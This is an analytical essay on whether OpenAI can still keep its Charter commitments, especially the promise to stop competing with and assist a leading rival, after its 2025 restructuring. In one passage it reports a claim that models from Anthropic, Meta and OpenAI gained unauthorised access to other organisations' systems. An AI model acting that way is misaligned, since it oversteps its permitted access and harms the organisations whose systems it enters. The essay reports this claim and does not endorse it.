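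On matters other than safety, OpenAI answers its critics by pointing to the nonprofit's control. Its lawyers stressed in May 2025 that the nonprofit alone would appoint PBC directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". According to Not For Private Gain, the certificate also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. At closing, stockholders other than the nonprofit held 74% of the company. If votes follow shareholdings, they would need about nine-tenths of their combined votes to reach two-thirds without the nonprofit, so this is a limited threat to its control.

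The overlap between the boards is a bigger problem. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, says that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September 2026. The nine who sit on both boards would have to supervise themselves if the PBC neglected the Charter.

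### What replaced the profit cap

Altman explained in his May 2025 letter why OpenAI should remove its profit cap. The capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", he wrote, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". Presumably he meant that competition would hold profits down and make the cap less important. That may be right, but the cap existed for the case in which one company pulls far ahead, and Altman did not say what would protect the public if that happened.

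All of OpenAI's owners now hold ordinary stock. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit started with 26%, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft with roughly 27%, and employees and other investors with the remaining 47%. The nonprofit also received a warrant that entitles it to acquire more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of shares grows with the price, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many that could be.

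Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors and employees could have received $1 trillion in total before reaching their caps (the real figure is not public). Under the old rule, leaving aside its own small capped stake, the nonprofit would have received nothing from the first trillion and everything after that. Its new flat 26% stake is worth more until the total reaches about $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, the old rule would have given the nonprofit $4 trillion, while the new one gives it $1.3 trillion plus whatever the warrant adds. So the new rule is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is very successful, but probably much worse in the extreme case that the cap was designed for.

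OpenAI argues that the nonprofit can use the money sooner. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society resilient to AI. Altman emphasized access at least as much. He said that letting people use ChatGPT was one of the most direct ways he could imagine to fulfil the mission. On that view, benefits reach people mainly through the product.

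Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the attorneys general to reject an earlier proposal for a $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI had in practice operated as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. Not For Private Gain welcomed the increase from the roughly $30 billion reported in January 2025, but said the public had lost out unless the warrant made up for the missing above-cap profits. The coalition also worried that the warrant would tempt the nonprofit to favour speed over caution.

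The nonprofit has started spending slowly. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain said this was less than 1% of the nonprofit's stake, then worth close to $200 billion, and contrasted the plan with Altman's expectation of having something he would call AGI by the end of 2026. By December the nonprofit was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

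Removing the cap did not break the Charter's terms. Of the critics' complaints, the one about control of AGI has the firmest basis in the Charter's text, because the Charter commits OpenAI to using any influence over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. Not For Private Gain says neither protection survived the restructuring. The nonprofit keeps its say over safety and over who sits on the PBC's board, but it no longer has a separate right to decide what happens to AGI.

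### What leaders said under oath

OpenAI's leaders testified when Musk's lawsuit came to trial in spring 2026, but their reported testimony hardly touched on the Charter. It came closest when Brockman was asked about his stake and his "duty to humanity". Altman testified about, among other things, a "hair-raising" conversation with Musk.

Taylor also gave evidence about how the new structure works. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, raises this as a concern because the agreements with the attorneys general give the nonprofit authority over safety. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny that authority.

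Kolter's testimony suggests the nonprofit does use it. He said his committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He reported no pushback from the company. His testimony is the best public evidence that the nonprofit can restrain the PBC, although he was describing his own committee's work and the public does not know which models were delayed or why.

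Musk lost because he sued too late, so the trial did not produce a ruling on the Charter. In June 2026, the month after the verdict, OpenAI took a first step towards selling shares to the public (Associated Press, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that, after the sale, the nonprofit will keep its power over directors and its committee will keep its rights over safety.

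## The promise to stop competing and assist a rival

Keeping the stop-and-assist promise would probably require OpenAI to give up more than keeping any other promise in the Charter, and the company's leaders have rarely discussed it in public. They described it most directly in 2019 and 2023, while investors' returns were still capped. Since then Altman and Brockman have said a lot about slowing down and about cooperation between laboratories, but OpenAI could do both without ever ceasing to compete with a rival.

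### Statements in 2019 and 2023

When Brockman and Sutskever announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, they wrote that OpenAI was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors". They wanted to avoid a competitive race that would make it hard to prioritise safety.

They said this willingness was "described in our Charter", although the Charter mentions neither mergers nor payouts. The post is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought "assisting" might involve, a year after publishing the clause. They also said it in front of prospective investors, who had the most to lose. But they wrote "willing", which is weaker than the Charter's "commit".

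Altman returned to the clause in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He listed it alongside the profit cap as part of a structure meant to give OpenAI the right incentives, and described it as a clause about helping other organisations to advance safety instead of racing them late in AGI's development. That is slightly narrower than the Charter, in which OpenAI promises to assist the whole rival project, not only its safety work.

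Neither Altman nor Brockman seems to have said publicly since then whether the clause still binds the company.

### Altman's principles of April 2026

In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) set out five principles that guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He restated the mission but did not mention the Charter or include the stop-and-assist clause. The passage closest to that clause is about working with others on unsolved problems.

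| | The Charter's clause (2018) | The nearest passage in *Our principles* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first | Serious alignment, safety or societal problems need solving |
| What OpenAI would do | Stop competing and start assisting | Collaborate before "proceeding further" |
| With whom | The project that is ahead | Governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" |
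| Strength of the wording | "We commit" | "We expect" |

The new passage covers more situations than the 2018 clause because it could also apply when OpenAI is in the lead. But it is only a prediction, and it assumes that OpenAI will continue its own work afterwards.

In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) treated the two texts as old and new versions of the same document and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes further than the evidence, because a copy of OpenAI's Charter page from 16 August 2026 still has the whole clause, including the two-year example, and still introduces the Charter as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". OpenAI had also assured two attorneys general six months before April that the PBC would use those principles.

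Still, OpenAI uses the newer list when it explains itself. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its work was guided by "five core principles" and linked to Altman's text. In that text, Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not explain how the five principles relate to the Charter.

### Statements in autumn 2026

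Brockman gave Stratechery a long interview in early September, around the launch of OpenAI's Astra model (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). He called the mission "invariant" and said OpenAI wanted to advance safety, security, alignment and capability together. Neither he nor the interviewer mentioned the Charter's promise to stop competing and assist a rival.

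Later that month Altman told the UN Security Council that being in a competitive race was no reason to make rash decisions, and that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down" before and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Slowing down is close to the spirit of the clause, but a company that does so keeps its own project and can speed up again.

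In October Altman spoke to employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, as reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Long Yue (龙玥), in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a Chinese-language summary of that report, gives the details:

- An international agency, modelled on the one for atomic energy, would enforce safety standards. Altman preferred this option.
- The leading laboratories would merge or pool their output. Altman called this the "Demis" plan, after DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis.
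- One company would pull ahead and use its wealth to deprive everyone else of computing power. Altman said this was obviously bad and that he had included it for completeness.

The second option resembles the merger that Brockman and Sutskever said in 2019 they would accept. But Altman reportedly told staff that the first two options needed large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI could not currently give ground in the competition. Of his reported remarks, this is the hardest to reconcile with the clause. But it is third-hand and translated, so the exact wording shouldn't carry much weight, and he may have meant only that OpenAI would not give ground alone.

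On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that commercial competition "drives progress", widens people's options and makes it harder for a few companies to gather power. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious laboratories are not left behind. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

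This proposal and the Charter's clause both respond to the danger of a race. In 2018 OpenAI said it would stop competing if a responsible rival came close to building AGI first, whereas in November 2026 its leaders wanted every laboratory to keep competing under common limits.

There is a respectable argument for the change. If OpenAI stopped competing and used its staff and computers to help the leader, the result could be one extremely powerful project, and OpenAI also promises in the Charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. The two commitments may conflict in a way that was less obvious when OpenAI was a small nonprofit. But if that is why its leaders now prefer shared limits, they could say so and amend the clause openly.

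### Whether a rival has already triggered the clause

The argument that the clause already applies starts from the leaders' forecasts. Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and Brockman told Stratechery that "we’re into the AGI era now". If they are right, even a competitor a year behind OpenAI would reach AGI by the end of 2027, within the clause's two-year window. OpenAI has strong competitors. Desmarais notes that Anthropic's valuation had matched OpenAI's by April, and Brockman accepted that there was "some truth" in the complaint that OpenAI had been late to AI agents.

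These forecasts, however, are mainly about OpenAI. The clause applies when another project comes close to AGI "before we do", and a chief executive who expects his own laboratory to build AGI within months thinks his company is close. His timeline makes it easy for a rival to pass the two-year test, but it doesn't help show that the rival came close before OpenAI did. Valuations don't show this either, because they reflect expected profits. Critics would need evidence that a particular rival was ahead, and the best evidence is in unreleased models that outsiders cannot examine.

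It is also hard to say when anyone has reached AGI. Brockman called it an "almost" blurry thing. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn’t played out like that at all". The promise depends on who gets close to AGI first, so it is difficult to apply when people disagree about what counts as AGI. The system Altman has in mind may not meet the Charter's definition, which requires it to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

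OpenAI called the two-year test only a "typical" condition, so the company could refuse to assist a rival with a 60% chance of success. But a rival with a 40% chance might qualify in an unusual case.

The promise also depends on the rival being "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and OpenAI could interpret those terms strictly enough to exclude every rival. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since people who left OpenAI over safety founded it, but OpenAI's leaders may disagree. In August Altman warned on a podcast about a few powerful players controlling AI. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* says people took this as a reference to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some OpenAI employees also heard criticism of Anthropic in Altman's third scenario, according to Long. OpenAI could also point to safety failures elsewhere. Not For Private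 Gain (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but it could not do much to assist a qualifying rival that did not want its help. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the "deep schism" between OpenAI and Anthropic for the race towards more powerful models.

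Critics cannot show from public evidence that a rival has triggered the clause, but they have a better argument about its purpose. OpenAI wrote the clause because it feared that a race late in AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions. Its leaders now argue that careful laboratories risk being left behind unless everyone accepts the same rules. If the danger is that close, OpenAI should already know how it would apply the clause.

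### Whether a company with shareholders can make this promise

In 2017 Altman said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don’t ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Not For Private Gain quoted the remark in its April 2025 letter. OpenAI now has ordinary shareholders and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and many people would conclude that it can no longer credibly promise to stop competing.

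A promise like this is credible if the people who made it will still want to keep it when the time comes, or if somebody else can force them to. If OpenAI stopped competing, it would presumably lose customers, staff and much of the growth that investors have paid for. Investors in 2019 had at least signed agreements accepting that they might get nothing, which buyers of ordinary stock have not done.

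OpenAI's defenders can reply that the nonprofit, not the shareholders, appoints the PBC's directors, and that the mission-only rule covers the directors' decisions on safety. Altman similarly says in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

There is some evidence that he means it. The nonprofit's safety committee has delayed models, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. The November post, quoted by Constantin, says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

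But the stop-and-assist clause would require a much bigger sacrifice than a pause, and its threshold is vaguer. OpenAI's record with the easier promise to pause is mixed. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, calls for it to stop developing a model once the model reaches a "critical" level. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI did pause some work as Astra approached that level in hacking. However, OpenAI was supposed to write the safeguards for such models into the framework beforehand, and it had still not done so by September, after it had restarted its largest training run and classed Astra as critical.

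The nonprofit also has money at stake. Its shares in the PBC were worth close to $200 billion in September, so if a decision to stop competing halved the share price, the nonprofit would lose nearly $100 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. PBC directors are not allowed to weigh that loss in a safety decision, because the nonprofit is a stockholder like any other. But the nonprofit's directors could sincerely believe that the money would do more for humanity than honoring the clause.

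Some leaders also have personal financial interests at stake. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold equity in Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. This doesn't prove that they would put their own money first, but it makes a costly promise to stop competing harder to believe.

A merger would reduce the conflict because OpenAI's shareholders could receive shares in the combined company. They might then lose, for example, a fifth of their investment instead of most of it. This may be why Brockman and Sutskever mentioned merging.

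OpenAI may be able to make the promise credibly, because its directors are legally free to keep it and a merger could reduce what the company would lose by doing so. But no one has both a strong reason to insist that OpenAI keep the promise and a clear power to do so.

### A rival with a 60% chance of AGI

Suppose that in early 2027 a group of OpenAI researchers estimates that a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and that OpenAI has a 40% chance. The rival meets the Charter's example condition of a better-than-even chance, and because it is also ahead of OpenAI, it is clear who came close first.

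Someone would first have to take the estimate to the board. The Charter does not require the researchers or their managers to do that, or even to make such estimates. Management could also dispute the figure, because the researchers cannot see the rival's unreleased models and a modest change in their assumptions might lower it from 60% to 45%.

If the estimate reached the PBC's directors, they would have to decide whether it was a safety and security issue or a matter of business strategy. They could weigh shareholders' losses only if they treated it as business strategy. Outsiders might never learn which they had chosen.

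The nonprofit's safety committee could step in if this counted as a safety matter. Not For Private Gain describes the committee's main power as a right to approve the PBC's actions, up to halting a model's release. That power would be useful for the "stop competing" half of the clause, but it is much less clear that the committee could order OpenAI to send engineers or computing power to a competitor.

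The directors would next have to judge whether the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious. If they decided it was not, the nonprofit could replace them, but most of its directors sit on both boards and would be overruling themselves. Assuming a simple majority is enough, Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the nonprofit's board, would need four of the other nine to join them.

If the directors agreed to help, they would have to negotiate with the rival, which might want OpenAI's computers but not its people, or might want nothing from OpenAI at all. Sharing safety research would be fairly simple, but a merger would need the nonprofit's written approval and, if it changed who controlled the PBC, advance notice to California. The odds could also shift during the negotiations. If OpenAI made a breakthrough and its own chance of success rose to 70%, its directors could argue that the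 condition no longer held, because the Charter doesn't say whether the duty lapses when the lead changes.

A merger would require management to raise the matter, the directors to accept the estimate and find that the rival qualifies, the rival to agree to terms, and the nonprofit to approve. If each of these five steps had an independent 80% chance of happening, the chance of all five would be about 33%. The real odds are unknown, and the steps are surely not independent, since directors who wanted to keep the promise would push it through several of them. But the process can fail at any step without anyone openly deciding to break the Charter.

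An attorney general could intervene if it did fail, but would have to learn about the estimate, which would probably be confidential, and then show that OpenAI's judgment was a breach rather than a reasonable reading of a vague text.

### The annual mission report

OpenAI could fill many of these gaps in the annual mission report that its agreements with the two states require the PBC to publish. In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say in the first report whether it is still committed to the clause and what it has done to prepare to carry it out. The coalition argued that the commitment distinguishes OpenAI's mission from that of an ordinary AI company.

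OpenAI could meet this request by saying who is responsible for monitoring the condition, whether it treats the matter as a safety and security issue, and what sort of help it has in mind. It would not have to name a rival or reveal its forecasts.

When the coalition wrote, it expected the report soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, although a quiet release could have gone unnoticed.
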